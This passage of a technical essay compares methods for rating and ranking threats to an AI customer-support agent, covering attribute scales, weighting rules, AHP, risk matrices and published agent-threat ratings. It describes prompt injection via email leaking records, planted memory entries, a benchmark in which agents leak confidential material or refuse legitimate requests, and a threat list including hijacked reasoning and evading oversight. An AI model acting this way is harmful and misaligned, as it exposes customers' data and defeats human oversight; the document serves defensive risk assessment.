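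The adjustments are also ambiguous. The printed formula for the attacker adjustment uses the unadjusted risk, so it omits the reduction for the team's maturity. The text, however, describes the attacker adjustment as a further refinement of the maturity adjustment. On that reading, the two would cancel out in this example, and the shop would treat only manipulated inputs this year.

In this example the adjustments move every threat in the same direction, because one person is responsible for the whole chatbot and faces one set of attackers. They affect how many threats the shop treats but are almost no help in deciding which to treat first. The same would be true of the support agent if one team ran all of it. Seralidou and colleagues call the maturity scoring heuristic and leave validation and trials in live projects to future work. The phases are a sensible checklist, and a weak team is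 a real risk. But until someone validates the scoring, the owners would do better to record the team's weaknesses separately than to let them move every threat up or down a level.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, takes a less numerical approach. It sorts AI risks under six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. These dimensions contain 19 narrower risk areas. T4, for example, belongs under auditability, which is part of transparency.

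The assessor first gives each dimension a protection requirement of low, medium or high. The rating depends on the damage that a failure in that dimension could do, including injury, property damage, non-material harm to the people affected and indirect losses such as a damaged reputation. It does not take into account how likely the failure is.

A dimension with a low requirement needs no further work. For example, an assessor can skip fairness if the application neither handles personal data nor significantly affects people. Reliability is the exception, because its requirement can never be low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if a malfunction could have no bad consequences, a system that produced random outputs would do just as well.

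For each dimension rated medium or high, the assessor works through the risk areas in turn, identifying the risks, setting an objective, choosing criteria to show whether the system meets it, and documenting the measures taken. The criteria are numerical where possible, but the catalogue has no universal thresholds, since an error rate that is fine for suggesting words would be unacceptable for verifying signatures. Finally, the assessor checks for trade-offs across all six dimensions, such as logs that improve transparency but store more personal data.

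The first step saves a lot of work on a narrow industrial system, but it would save much less on the support agent, which handles personal data, makes decisions about customers and acts largely alone. The owners might reasonably rate every dimension medium or higher. They would then have to examine all 19 areas, and the three levels would do little to distinguish one area from another.

The catalogue also predates modern agents, as the German original appeared in 2021. The method assumes a single machine-learning component with clear boundaries. Users can examine several components separately, but the method doesn't cover how they interact. Many of the support agent's problems come from such interactions, for instance between the model, its memory and the booking database. The catalogue's dimensions are still a good source of attributes, and its practice of rating potential damage before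 any detailed analysis is worth copying.

### Extending a security standard

Companies that already manage security risk may prefer to extend their existing method. Many use ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information-security risks, on which AI_TAF also builds. IT Innovation Centre's *F-TRAIDS* describes a five-month project in which University of Southampton researchers set out to extend the standard to trustworthiness. They would treat the loss of an attribute such as explainability as a consequence of a threat, just as the standard treats the loss of confidentiality.

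Senior and Taylor have begun to build this into Spyderisk, a Southampton tool that automates much of an ISO 27005 assessment. A user draws the system as connected parts and rates how much each possible loss would matter, which is an asset-based form of impact rating. The software then finds the threats that apply and estimates their likelihood. The new version adds three possible consequences: data can lose fairness, data can lose accuracy, and a process can stop treating its inputs fairly.

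Losing one trustworthiness attribute can cause the loss of another. In one of the paper's examples, someone corrupts a model's training data, which makes the training algorithm unreliable. The algorithm then produces faulty parameters, which make the model unreliable and, in turn, its predictions inaccurate. Checking the model before use would stop the failure from spreading further.

T2 could develop in a similar way. A false entry damages the integrity of the agent's memory, which then makes the agent's answers inaccurate. If the agent starts granting refunds under the invented policy, customers who never ask for one are treated worse than those who do. A rating for T2 that covered only the corrupted memory would leave out most of the harm.

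So far the extension focuses on accuracy and fairness in machine-learning systems. The consequences it adds do not include a loss of accountability, and Senior and Taylor describe the work as ongoing. They don't report a comparison with real incidents or with experts' ratings, so it is too early to know whether the tool rates impact better than a person working from a list.

### Measuring attributes instead of judging them

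All of these schemes rely on somebody's judgement of how much damage a threat would do. Another possibility is to test an agent and measure how well it holds up on each attribute. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, propose a method for this, the Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF). It covers five properties:

- Reliability: the agent completes legitimate tasks correctly.
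- Robustness: it behaves as intended despite hostile or faulty input.
- Safety: it stays within its permissions and seeks confirmation for risky actions.
- Social-ethical alignment: it acts fairly, resists manipulation and protects sensitive information about other people.
- Operational integrity: it copes with tool failures and tight budgets, and its actions remain traceable.

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in a simulated workplace, where agents could search documents, query a database, read and write files, and send messages. In one safety scenario, a user claims that the legal department wants confidential material sent to an outside auditor. In a fairness scenario, the user falsely claims that last week the agent helped filter people by whether they had children. Refusing a legitimate request counts as a reliability failure, so an agent cannot earn a perfect score by refusing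 everything.

Each scenario has a severity from 1 to 5. To calculate an agent's risk-weighted failure, the researchers add up the severities of the scenarios it failed and divide by the total for all scenarios. In a smaller pilot with 24 scenarios, for example, an agent running on the model Qwen3-8B failed four with a combined severity of 17 out of 81, a risk-weighted failure of 21 percent.

The researchers used the pilot's failures to design two controls. One labels everything a tool returns as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it. The other blocks high-risk actions, such as sending messages, to imitate a human approval step. With both in place, the pilot agent failed one scenario instead of four. The researchers then ran 13 other systems through the 100 scenarios, with and without the controls. In the table, the columns for individual properties show the share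 of scenarios each system passed without the controls.

| System | Robustness | Safety | Social-ethical | Risk-weighted failure | With two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 90% | 68% | 83% | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 55% | 61% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 80% | 64% | 39% | 30.1% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95% | 18% | 61% | 33.3% | 8.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95% | 23% | 39% | 37.4% | 16.4% |
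| Mistral-Large-3 | 95% | 27% | 28% | 39.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 14% | 28% | 40.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 60% | 36% | 50% | 41.8% | 1.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 60% | 14% | 61% | 43.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 9% | 11% | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55% | 27% | 44% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 18% | 39% | 48.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 45% | 14% | 22% | 58.7% | 35.8% |

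Every system passed at least 85 percent of the scenarios for reliability and for operational integrity. Safety was the weakest property overall. According to the paper's text, the median safety score was 18 percent and only GLM-5 passed half of the safety scenarios. However, the paper's figures show a median of 23 percent and three systems above half.

The profiles show differences between attributes that a single score would hide. Qwen3-32B passed every robustness scenario, resisting instructions hidden in documents, but failed nearly all the safety scenarios. Many of its failures came from harmful requests that users made directly. Labeling tool output cannot help with those, and Qwen3-32B's risk-weighted failure hardly fell with that control in place.

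Small differences between systems mean little. GLM-5 passed 15 of 22 safety scenarios. If those 22 were a random sample of similar situations, the 95 percent interval for its true pass rate would be about 47 to 84 percent, which includes the scores of the next two systems. A perfect result with the controls in place, with no failures in 100 scenarios, is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so a safety score of 23 percent doesn't mean that an agent breaks the rules in 77 percent of its daily work.

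Measurements like these cannot replace the owners' judged impact ratings, because the test measures how often an agent fails, which is evidence about likelihood. An agent fails one scenario whether it leaks one record or a million. HAAF also counts forbidden actions that the approval step blocks, although no harm follows.

The severity ratings that bring impact into the score are judgements. The researchers gave reliability scenarios a severity of 1 or 2 and safety scenarios a 4 or 5. Those ratings may suit many offices, but a booking company could reasonably consider corrupted bookings one of the worst things that could happen to it.

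T4 shows another gap. HAAF defines operational integrity to include traceable actions, but its scenarios for that property test whether agents cope with limited resources and recover from errors. An agent could pass all of them even if the company's logs were very incomplete. Such tests are good for finding out which attributes an agent tends to damage, but someone still has to judge how much that damage matters.

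### Rating the support agent's threats

The owners decide to rate their threats on privacy, reliability and accountability, the attributes on which the four threats differ most. They use a scale from 0 to 4, and agree on what each level means before rating anything:

- 0: no damage
- 1: slight damage that staff can fix in their ordinary work
- 2: moderate damage that takes real effort to put right
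- 3: serious damage that affects many customers but that staff can correct
- 4: severe damage that is hard or impossible to undo

As before, the ratings are illustrative. Each one assumes that the threat has succeeded, so T4 gets no extra points for being likely.

| Threat | Privacy | Reliability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: injected instruction leaks records | 4: nobody can recall the leaked records | 1: the agent mishandles one email, but bookings stay correct | 2: staff must work out which email caused the leak |
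| T2: planted memory entry skews answers | 1: the entry may mix up two customers' details | 3: many customers get wrong answers until staff find the entry | 2: staff must trace the answers to an entry made weeks earlier |
| T3: faulty bulk update corrupts bookings | 0: no data leave the company | 4: many bookings are wrong, and some customers find out only when they travel | 1: the log shows the update but perhaps not the reason for it |
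| T4: incomplete logs leave actions untraceable | 0: a missing record exposes nobody's data | 1: bookings stay correct, but errors take longer to find | 4: the company may never be able to explain a disputed change |

People can use the written reasons to challenge a rating later. For example, T3 is rated 4 for reliability on the assumption that the company has no tested backup. If the company could restore the bookings within an hour, a 2 would be more accurate.

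The owners left out security on purpose. T1 is a security failure, but most of its harm is to privacy, and rating both would count the same leak twice. Leaving out fairness is harder to defend. Omitting an attribute from the table has the same effect as rating it 0 for every threat, so the owners should add fairness if the agent has any discretion over refunds.

The table also rates each threat as if it happened alone. T3 gets only a 1 for accountability because the log shows the faulty update. If the update fell in one of the log gaps that make up T4, a higher rating would be more accurate.

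For any two threats in the table, each is worse than the other on at least one of the three attributes. T1 does the most damage to privacy, T3 to reliability and T4 to accountability. T2 damages privacy more than T3 does, and reliability more than T4 does. The threats therefore can't be ranked by overall impact until the owners decide how much each attribute matters.

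## Combining the attribute ratings into one order

To rank the four threats, the owners need a rule that combines each threat's three ratings into one severity value. The common rules differ mainly in whether light damage to one attribute can offset heavy damage to another, and they rank the support agent's threats differently.

### Four rules for combining ratings

The most common rule is the weighted sum, according to Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009) in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual on decisions with several objectives. The owners multiply each rating (*r*) by a weight (*w*) for its attribute and add the results:

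S = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

With a weight of 1 for every attribute, T1 scores 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, T2 scores 6, and T3 and T4 score 5 each. T2 comes second, although none of its ratings is above 3, because its damage to the three attributes adds up. T3 scores lower than T2 despite its 4 for reliability because its privacy rating is 0.

A sum also treats every step on the scale as equally large, but the owners' scale is ordinal, and the step from 3 (serious but correctable) to 4 (hard or impossible to undo) may well be the biggest. If the owners counted a 4 as 8 points, T1 would score 11, T3 and T4 would score 9, and T2 would fall to last place with 6.

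When ratings are added together, high ratings on some attributes can hide a serious problem in another. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score for skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The score is a weighted sum of four signals between 0 and 1, one of which drops to 0 if analysis finds critical violations. With equal weights, a skill with critical violations would still score 0.75 if the other three signals were all 1.

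The maximum rule allows no offsetting. A threat's severity is simply its highest rating:

S = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

Now T1, T3 and T4 tie at 4, and T2 falls from second to last with 3. This rule suits a company that cares most about avoiding irreversible harm. But it ignores every rating below the highest, so T1 would still get a 4 if it corrupted every booking as well as leaking the records. It also produces many ties. The owners could break them by comparing the second-highest ratings, which would put T1 ahead of T3 and T4.

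Multiplying scores has a similar effect to the maximum rule, as long as high scores are good. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines an AI model's safety score with 100 minus its capability score using a weighted geometric mean, so a safety score near zero or a capability score near 100 pulls down the result. This method wouldn't suit the owners' harm ratings, because T3 and T4 both have a 0 for privacy, so their products would be zero and they would look harmless.

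Another rule sets a limit for one or more attributes and works as a veto. Someone choosing between products can reject any that falls below a minimum standard, however good it is otherwise. A company can't reject a threat, so here the veto moves it up the list:

If *r* ≥ limit for any attribute, the threat goes into the top group. Within each group, the weighted sum decides.

If a limit of 4 applies only to privacy, T1 ranks first and the other threats follow in order of their sums. If it applies to all three attributes, T1, T3 and T4 rank above T2.

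*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines a weighted sum with a veto. The tool reads the record of an agent's run and scores the run out of 100 on each of ten attributes. It then takes a weighted sum of the scores, but caps the total at 30 if the score for security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent's answer matches what its tools returned) or execution integrity (whether it took the expected steps) is 29.9 or less. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with 20 for security and 100 for everything else would get 93.6 without the cap, but gets 30 with it.

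Because of the cap, raising this agent's security score from 29.9 to 30 would lift its total from 30 to 94.4. The choice of vetoes is also odd. Execution integrity has the lowest weight because Nag and colleagues consider it only "a quality signal", yet it can cap the total. Instruction integrity, which measures whether the user's request survived attempts to alter it, shares the highest weight but has no veto. An agent that scored 0 on it and 100 on everything else would still total 85.

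Under strict priority, the owners put the attributes in order of importance. They then rank the threats by the first attribute, using the second only to break ties and the third only to break any that remain. With privacy first and reliability second, the order is T1, T2, T3, T4. T2 ranks above T3 because a possible mix-up of two customers' details outranks any number of corrupted bookings. The rule is extreme. When ratings run from 0 to 4, it always gives the same order as weighting the three attributes 25, 5 and 1.

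| Rule | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | T1, T2, then T3 and T4 tied |
| Sum, accountability tripled | 11 | 10 | 7 | 13 | T4, T1, T2, T3 |
| Sum, reliability tripled | 9 | 12 | 13 | 7 | T3, T2, T1, T4 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | T1, T3 and T4 tied, then T2 |
| Limit of 4 on any attribute, then sum | Top, 7 | 6 | Top, 5 | Top, 5 | T1, then T3 and T4 tied, then T2 |
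| Strict priority (weights 25, 5, 1) | 107 | 42 | 21 | 9 | T1, T2, T3, T4 |

### Where the weights come from

Three of the six rows differ only in their weights, so the owners need a defensible way to choose them. One popular method is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare the attributes two at a time. As *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) explains, they answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important. Suppose the owners consider privacy twice as important as reliability and three times as important as accountability, and reliability twice as important as accountability:

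| | Privacy | Reliability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reliability | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

If A is this table and **w** the list of weights, AHP solves A**w** = λ**w** for the largest possible λ and scales the weights to add up to 1. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) sets out the formula. With three attributes, you can get the same weights by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three. Privacy gets 54 percent of the weight, reliability 30 percent and accountability 16 percent. With these weights, T1 scores 2.8, T2 scores 1.8, T3 scores 1.4 and T4 scores 1.0.

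The owners' answers contradict each other slightly. They rated privacy twice as important as reliability and reliability twice as important as accountability, which implies that privacy is four times as important as accountability, but they rated it three times as important. AHP measures such contradictions with a consistency ratio, which compares the inconsistency in the answers with that of random answers. The owners' ratio is about 0.01, below the usual limit of 0.10.

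Weights can have a good consistency ratio and still be wrong. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) used AHP to weight ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training. To save time, it used a language model in place of the whole expert panel and instructed the model to keep the ratio below 0.10. A low ratio indicates that the answers fit together, but they may not reflect the preferences of anyone who will use the ranges.

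Small human panels also have limits. For *DCI* (2026), an index of how far to trust open-source software packages, ten developers, all men between 25 and 40, compared nine factors. Each filled in 72 comparisons, though 36 of these are reciprocals of the other 36. *DCI* sensibly calls the resulting weights provisional.

Dodgson and colleagues report a deeper objection to AHP, called rank reversal. Standard AHP uses comparisons to score the options as well as to set the weights, and adding a new option can reverse the order of two others unrelated to it. The owners can avoid this by using AHP only for the weights and continuing to score the threats on their 0 to 4 scale.

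A further problem is that "Is privacy more important than reliability?" has no clear answer unless people know how much of each is at stake. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a car. Safety matters a great deal in a car, but it should barely affect the choice between five cars that are equally safe. The guide therefore says that weights must not rest on importance alone. It recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the full swing from the best to the worst result on each attribute.

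For the support agent, the owners would judge whether it is worse to go from no leak to leaked records that nobody can retrieve, or from correct bookings to errors that nobody can undo. The attribute with the worst swing gets a weight of 100, and one whose swing seems half as bad gets 50. Because the owners fixed the meaning of each level in advance, these weights will still make sense when they add a new threat or a control lowers an old rating.

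*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, advises against simple weighting and scoring, which it says "lacks an objective basis", but accepts swing weighting with an expert facilitator. This distinction is somewhat generous to swing weighting, which has people answer a better question but still depends on their judgement.

The guide also treats legal requirements and ethical standards as constraints, so a legal duty works better for the owners as a limit than as a weight. If the law requires the company to protect customer records, a limit guarantees that T1 will rank high, whereas a large weight on privacy only makes that likely.

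### Who should set them

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the people with a stake in a system choose which qualities to assess and how critical each one is. These people include regulators, developers, users and those who come across the system by chance. The booking company's panel should include customers, or at least someone who handles their complaints, because customers bear most of the harm from a leak or an unexplained change. The engineers who run the agent know more about how it fails, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide how much a leak matters.

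Dodgson and colleagues describe a practical way for a group to set weights. Everyone writes down a weight without discussion, and the group then sees the spread. Those with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons, and the group discusses them. Then the decision maker, or a few people with a broad view, settle the final figure. This prevents the first person to speak from setting the number, and it leaves the decision with someone accountable for it.

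If the panel still disagrees, it can continue with two sets of weights. People who can't agree on weights may still agree on which threats to treat. According to the manual, whose preferences should count most is ultimately a political question.

### Testing whether the order survives

Equal weights are also a choice, so the owners should check how other weights change the order. Giving privacy more weight extends T1's lead. Giving accountability twice the weight of the other two attributes ties T1 and T4 at 9 points, and any higher weight puts T4 first. If reliability is given more weight instead, T1 leads until the weight reaches 1.5, T2 leads between 1.5 and 2, and T3 leads above 2. Reasonable people could easily disagree about the weights by a factor of two, so T1's first place is not secure.

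Even smaller changes can reverse a close result. In the worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the largest of the four weights from 50 to 60 percent and reducing two others puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The result also depends on C's score on the first criterion, which the example gives inconsistently as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. With a score of 40, A would stay ahead under both sets of weights.

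Changing one weight at a time misses the effect of changing several together. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, draws thousands of random sets of weights and counts how often each option comes first. Using published test results for 21 language models, scored on six attributes such as privacy and fairness, Steinle found that only five models ever came first. Users with some idea of their priorities can draw more samples near them.

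The same method works for threats. If every possible set of three weights is equally likely, the support agent's ratings give these results for the weighted sum:

| Threat | Comes first | Comes first or second |
|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | 48% | 61% |
| T2: planted memory | 6% | 76% |
| T3: faulty bulk update | 24% | 28% |
| T4: untraceable actions | 22% | 34% |

T2 rarely comes first, but it is the threat most often in the top two, and no set of weights puts it last. Steinle warns that counting only first places can penalise options that often come second. This matters more for threats than for the language models he considers, because a user picks one model while a company usually treats several threats. If the owners could treat two, T2 would be a strong candidate on severity. However, T2 comes last under the maximum rule, which testing the weights alone would not show, so the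 rule needs testing too.

The owners can narrow the possible rankings by ruling out sets of weights that few people would defend. If they agree that no attribute matters more than twice as much as another, T1 comes first for 84 percent of the remaining sets and T2 for the other 16 percent. T3 and T4 can at best tie for first. The owners can therefore discuss whether anyone believes that accountability, for example, matters more than twice as much as privacy, instead of arguing about exact weights.

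### Counting the same harm twice

The owners left security out of their table because most of the harm from T1 is to privacy. Suppose they had included it and rated T1 a 4 and T4 a 0. With accountability tripled, T1 would score 15 to T4's 13 and return to first place. The extra column would have cancelled the effect of the panel's decision about accountability without anybody noticing. Under the maximum rule, the column would have changed nothing, since a second 4 doesn't raise T1's highest rating.

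Overlaps like this are common because lists of trustworthiness attributes are long. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* notes that the criteria often overlap or conflict. In *AgentAudit*, for example, a successful prompt injection can lower both the instruction integrity score and the security score.

Dodgson and colleagues offer a test that the owners could adapt. They would compare two imagined leaks of the same records, one caused by a break-in and the other by an honest mistake. If the break-in seems no worse, security adds nothing to the privacy rating. If it does seem worse, the owners should ask why. The reason may be that the attacker could still get into the system, which is a separate harm that only the security rating should cover.

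The two UK guides differ on whether one attribute may affect another. The 2024 guidance says that attributes should have no causal link. The 2009 manual allows one if people can judge each attribute without knowing the score on the other. For example, cars with better interiors cost more, but buyers care about comfort and price separately. The 2009 rule works better for agents because one failure often leads to another. A rating should count each harm once, whatever caused it, so if a planted memory leads to unfair refunds, the money customers lose counts as a separate harm.

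One solution is to use different rules for different groups of factors. *KYA* (2026), a framework for scoring agent risk, takes either the maximum or the sum of each group and documents why. For example, it adds up an agent's security capabilities because it treats them as separate powers. The owners could likewise take the higher of two overlapping ratings and add the rest.

Even when two harms are separate, their combined severity may not equal their sum. Losing the explanation for a booking change matters little if the booking is right but a great deal if it is wrong, so accountability matters more when reliability has also suffered. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses the Choquet integral to account for such interactions. This formula gives a weight to each attribute and to every combination of attributes. Three attributes need six weights, but the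 seven in NIST's list would need 126. It is simpler for a small company to merge the two interacting attributes or set a limit for one.

### Leaving the ratings as a profile

Because the order depends so much on the rule and the weights, the owners might prefer to keep the ratings separate. A profile of separate ratings shows what kind of harm each threat does, which helps with choosing a control. Chance and colleagues suggest a radar plot with one axis for each quality and a dashed line for its minimum level. In their invented example, a swarm of robots does well overall but falls short on idle time, and the remedy is a smaller swarm. An overall score might have hidden both the problem and the remedy. Chance and colleagues propose a star rating for buyers and the public, who may not want that detail.

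Profiles rarely settle the order of threats. Without weights, we can safely rank one threat above another only if it is at least as bad on every attribute and worse on at least one. No pair of the support agent's threats meets this condition. Steinle ran a similar comparison on his language models and could rule out only 10 of 21 in one set of tests and one of eight in another.

People who have to choose from a profile will also combine the ratings in their heads. Dodgson and colleagues warn that they tend to add up the rows, which assumes equal weights, or pick out the extreme values, which is close to the maximum rule. Neither method is wrong in itself, but other people can't see which one was used, so they can't challenge it.

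A limited budget forces the same trade-off. Suppose the owners have time to treat only one threat this quarter, and T1 and T4 are equally likely and cost the same to treat. Both are rated 1 for reliability, so the choice depends on privacy, where T1 leads by 4, and accountability, where T4 leads by 2. Under a weighted sum, choosing T4 means treating accountability as at least twice as important as privacy, even if the owners have never written down any weights.

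## Risk matrices and multiplied ratings

Most teams rank threats by combining the owners' likelihood ratings with the severity ratings in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity categories. Others multiply the two ratings.

### How a matrix is built

To build a risk matrix, a team defines a few categories of likelihood and a few of impact, which form the two axes of a table. The team gives each cell a risk level, usually coloured from green for low to red for high, and decides what each level requires, such as an immediate repair or a review next year.

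The levels can come from multiplication. Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa (2002), in *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, wrote the guide that NIST replaced in 2012. They gave each category a number and multiplied:

| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10, low | 50, medium | 100, high |
| Medium (0.5) | 5, low | 25, medium | 50, medium |
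| Low (0.1) | 1, low | 5, low | 10, low |

Products above 50 are high risks, those above 10 and up to 50 are medium, and the rest are low. Only one of the matrix's nine cells is high, but three would be if high risk began at exactly 50. Stoneburner and colleagues accept that the levels may be subjective.

The numbers being multiplied only stand for categories, so their products are not expected losses, although they look like them. This guide rates likelihood as high when an attacker is motivated and capable and the controls are ineffective. Those conditions make an attack likely, but a probability of 1.0 would mean it was certain.

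In its 2012 guide, NIST dropped the multiplication and simply printed a level for each cell:

| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
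| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

High and very high likelihood share a column because NIST gives them the same risk levels. The matrix also gives impact more weight than likelihood. NIST offers the numbers 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 for the five categories. If a team multiplies them, a threat with very high likelihood and moderate impact scores 50, and so does one with moderate likelihood and very high impact. But the matrix rates the first moderate and the second high. No thresholds on the product could separate the two, so multiplying NIST's numbers is a different method from using its matrix.

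The category definitions in a risk matrix need as much care as the ratings in its cells. For events without an attacker, NIST defines likelihood by frequency and rates anything between once a year and once in ten years as low. The owners' tests of T3 suggested about one faulty bulk update in five years. That rate fits a 3 on their scale if a 3 means about 20 percent, but it is low on NIST's scale. If the owners entered their 3 as moderate in NIST's matrix, they would overstate the risk.

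For attacks, NIST uses another table to combine the likelihood that someone attempts one with the likelihood that the attempt does harm. If an attempt is almost certain but unlikely to do harm, the overall likelihood is moderate. Multiplying the two probabilities would give a lower answer, since nearly 100 percent of a small probability is still small. NIST cautions that its ratings are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical likelihoods. The higher rating is still defensible for T1, because someone who is almost certain to send one malicious email will probably send more.

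Suppose the owners take each threat's highest attribute rating as its severity and treat a 4 as very high impact and a 3 as high. T1 and T4 are then very high risks, T3 is high and T2 is moderate. However, NIST reserves very high impact for threats with multiple severe or catastrophic effects, and T1, T3 and T4 each have only one 4. If a 4 instead means high impact and a 3 means moderate, T1 and T4 tie at high, and T2 and T3 tie at moderate. NIST suggests breaking such ties by considering how soon the harm would occur and how much would build up if the event happened repeatedly.

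### Scores with more than two factors

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives the usual formula for a risk score as likelihood times impact, each typically rated from 1 to 5. Some older methods use more factors.

DREAD is a method for rating threats on five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. It began with Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and appeared in a 2003 book by Howard and LeBlanc, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). In the common version, an assessor rates each factor from 1 to 10 and adds the ratings. A flaw that does almost no damage can therefore rank above one that does the worst possible damage. For example, a flaw rated 1 for damage and 10 for every other factor scores 41, while one rated 10 for damage and 7 for every other factor scores 38.

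Discoverability is the most disputed factor because it lowers the score of a serious flaw that is hard to find. Some organisations leave it out. The wiki entry *DREAD (risk assessment model)* reports that Microsoft itself abandoned the method because its ratings were inconsistent and subjective.

Manufacturers have long used a product of three ratings, the risk priority number, in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working through the ways in which a part or process can fail. Engineers rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to catch in time:

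RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Scores range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible. A disastrous but rare failure (10 × 2 × 5) and a trivial but constant one (2 × 10 × 5) both score 100.

Slow detection matters for agents, because a planted memory entry can go unnoticed for weeks. The owners already accounted for this when they gave T2 a 3 for reliability, reasoning that many customers would get wrong answers until staff found the entry. Multiplying by a detection factor would therefore count slow detection twice.

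### Published ratings for agent threats

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) rates nine threats to agents in companies. Its framework, ATFAA, covers likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection but doesn't combine them into a score.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the agent's reasoning | High | Critical | "Severe" |
| Corrupting its goals | Medium | Critical | High |
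| Poisoning its knowledge or memory | High | Severe, potentially critical | Extreme |
| Causing unauthorised actions | High | Critical | High |
| Exhausting computing resources | High | Medium | Low |
| Faking identities | High | Critical | High |
| Exploiting people's trust in the agent | "Very High" | Severe | Extreme |
| Flooding human reviewers with alerts | High | Severe | Medium |
| Evading oversight and hiding responsibility | Medium | Severe | Extreme |

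The two ratings in quotation marks aren't on the paper's scales. The highest likelihood rating is high, and difficulty of detection is rated low, medium, high or extreme. This is a small slip in a purely descriptive table, but it would matter if a team turned the ratings into scores. If the team numbered each scale from 1 upwards and multiplied the three ratings, causing unauthorised actions would score 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Hijacking the agent's reasoning would also score 27 if "severe" means high, but 36 if it means extreme. Memory poisoning would score 24 with severe impact and 36 with critical impact.

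Seven of the nine threats are rated high or above for likelihood and none is rated low, so likelihood hardly separates them. The ratings are based mainly on literature and theoretical analysis. A panel of seven researchers and practitioners reviewed how the threats were categorised, whether the attacks were feasible and how relevant they were to real systems, but the paper doesn't mention any check of the ratings. Narajala and Narayan call for attack tests and better ways to quantify the risks.

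MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* goes further and turns ratings into deadlines. MAESTRO is a method of threat modelling that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the people and other agents it deals with. The scoring guide uses four levels of severity and four of likelihood, though the two highest likelihood levels always give the same result:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Critical severity |
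|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| Likely or very likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

Five of the 16 possible combinations are critical, and a critical risk blocks deployment or use until the team has mitigated it. High risks need treatment within one or two sprints (short work periods, often two weeks), and medium risks need it within the quarter. Low risks can wait for the next review. If two threats tie, the one that more attackers could reach comes first. If they still tie, the one that is easier to carry out comes first.

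T1 probably counts as at least "likely", because anyone can email the agent and the techniques are well known. Exposure of confidential data counts as at least high severity, so T1 would be a critical risk and the owners would have to take the agent offline. That may be the right decision, but the owners should know about this consequence before they adopt the matrix. T3 and T4 are harder to rate, because the likelihood levels mostly describe how skilled an attacker would have to be.

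The guide then adjusts for existing controls:

Effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The levels run from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and implementation status is 0, 0.5 or 1. A partly implemented mail filter would lower T1 from 4 to 2, the same as a medium risk, whether it stopped 10 percent of attacks or 90 percent. The calculation also treats a critical risk as exactly twice a medium one, though the levels only rank risks and don't measure how far apart they are. MAESTRO presents the result as a starting point, and under its guide, teams are to assess residual risk separately.

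### The network-monitoring study

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, use MAESTRO's layers to find threats but score them with a formula of their own. Their system is an agent that watches network traffic, looks for attacks and adjusts its own settings. They rate each threat's likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E) as 1, 2 or 3, and multiply:

R = P × I × E

The last column below leaves out exploitability, for comparison.

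| Threat | P | I | E | Published score | P × I only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
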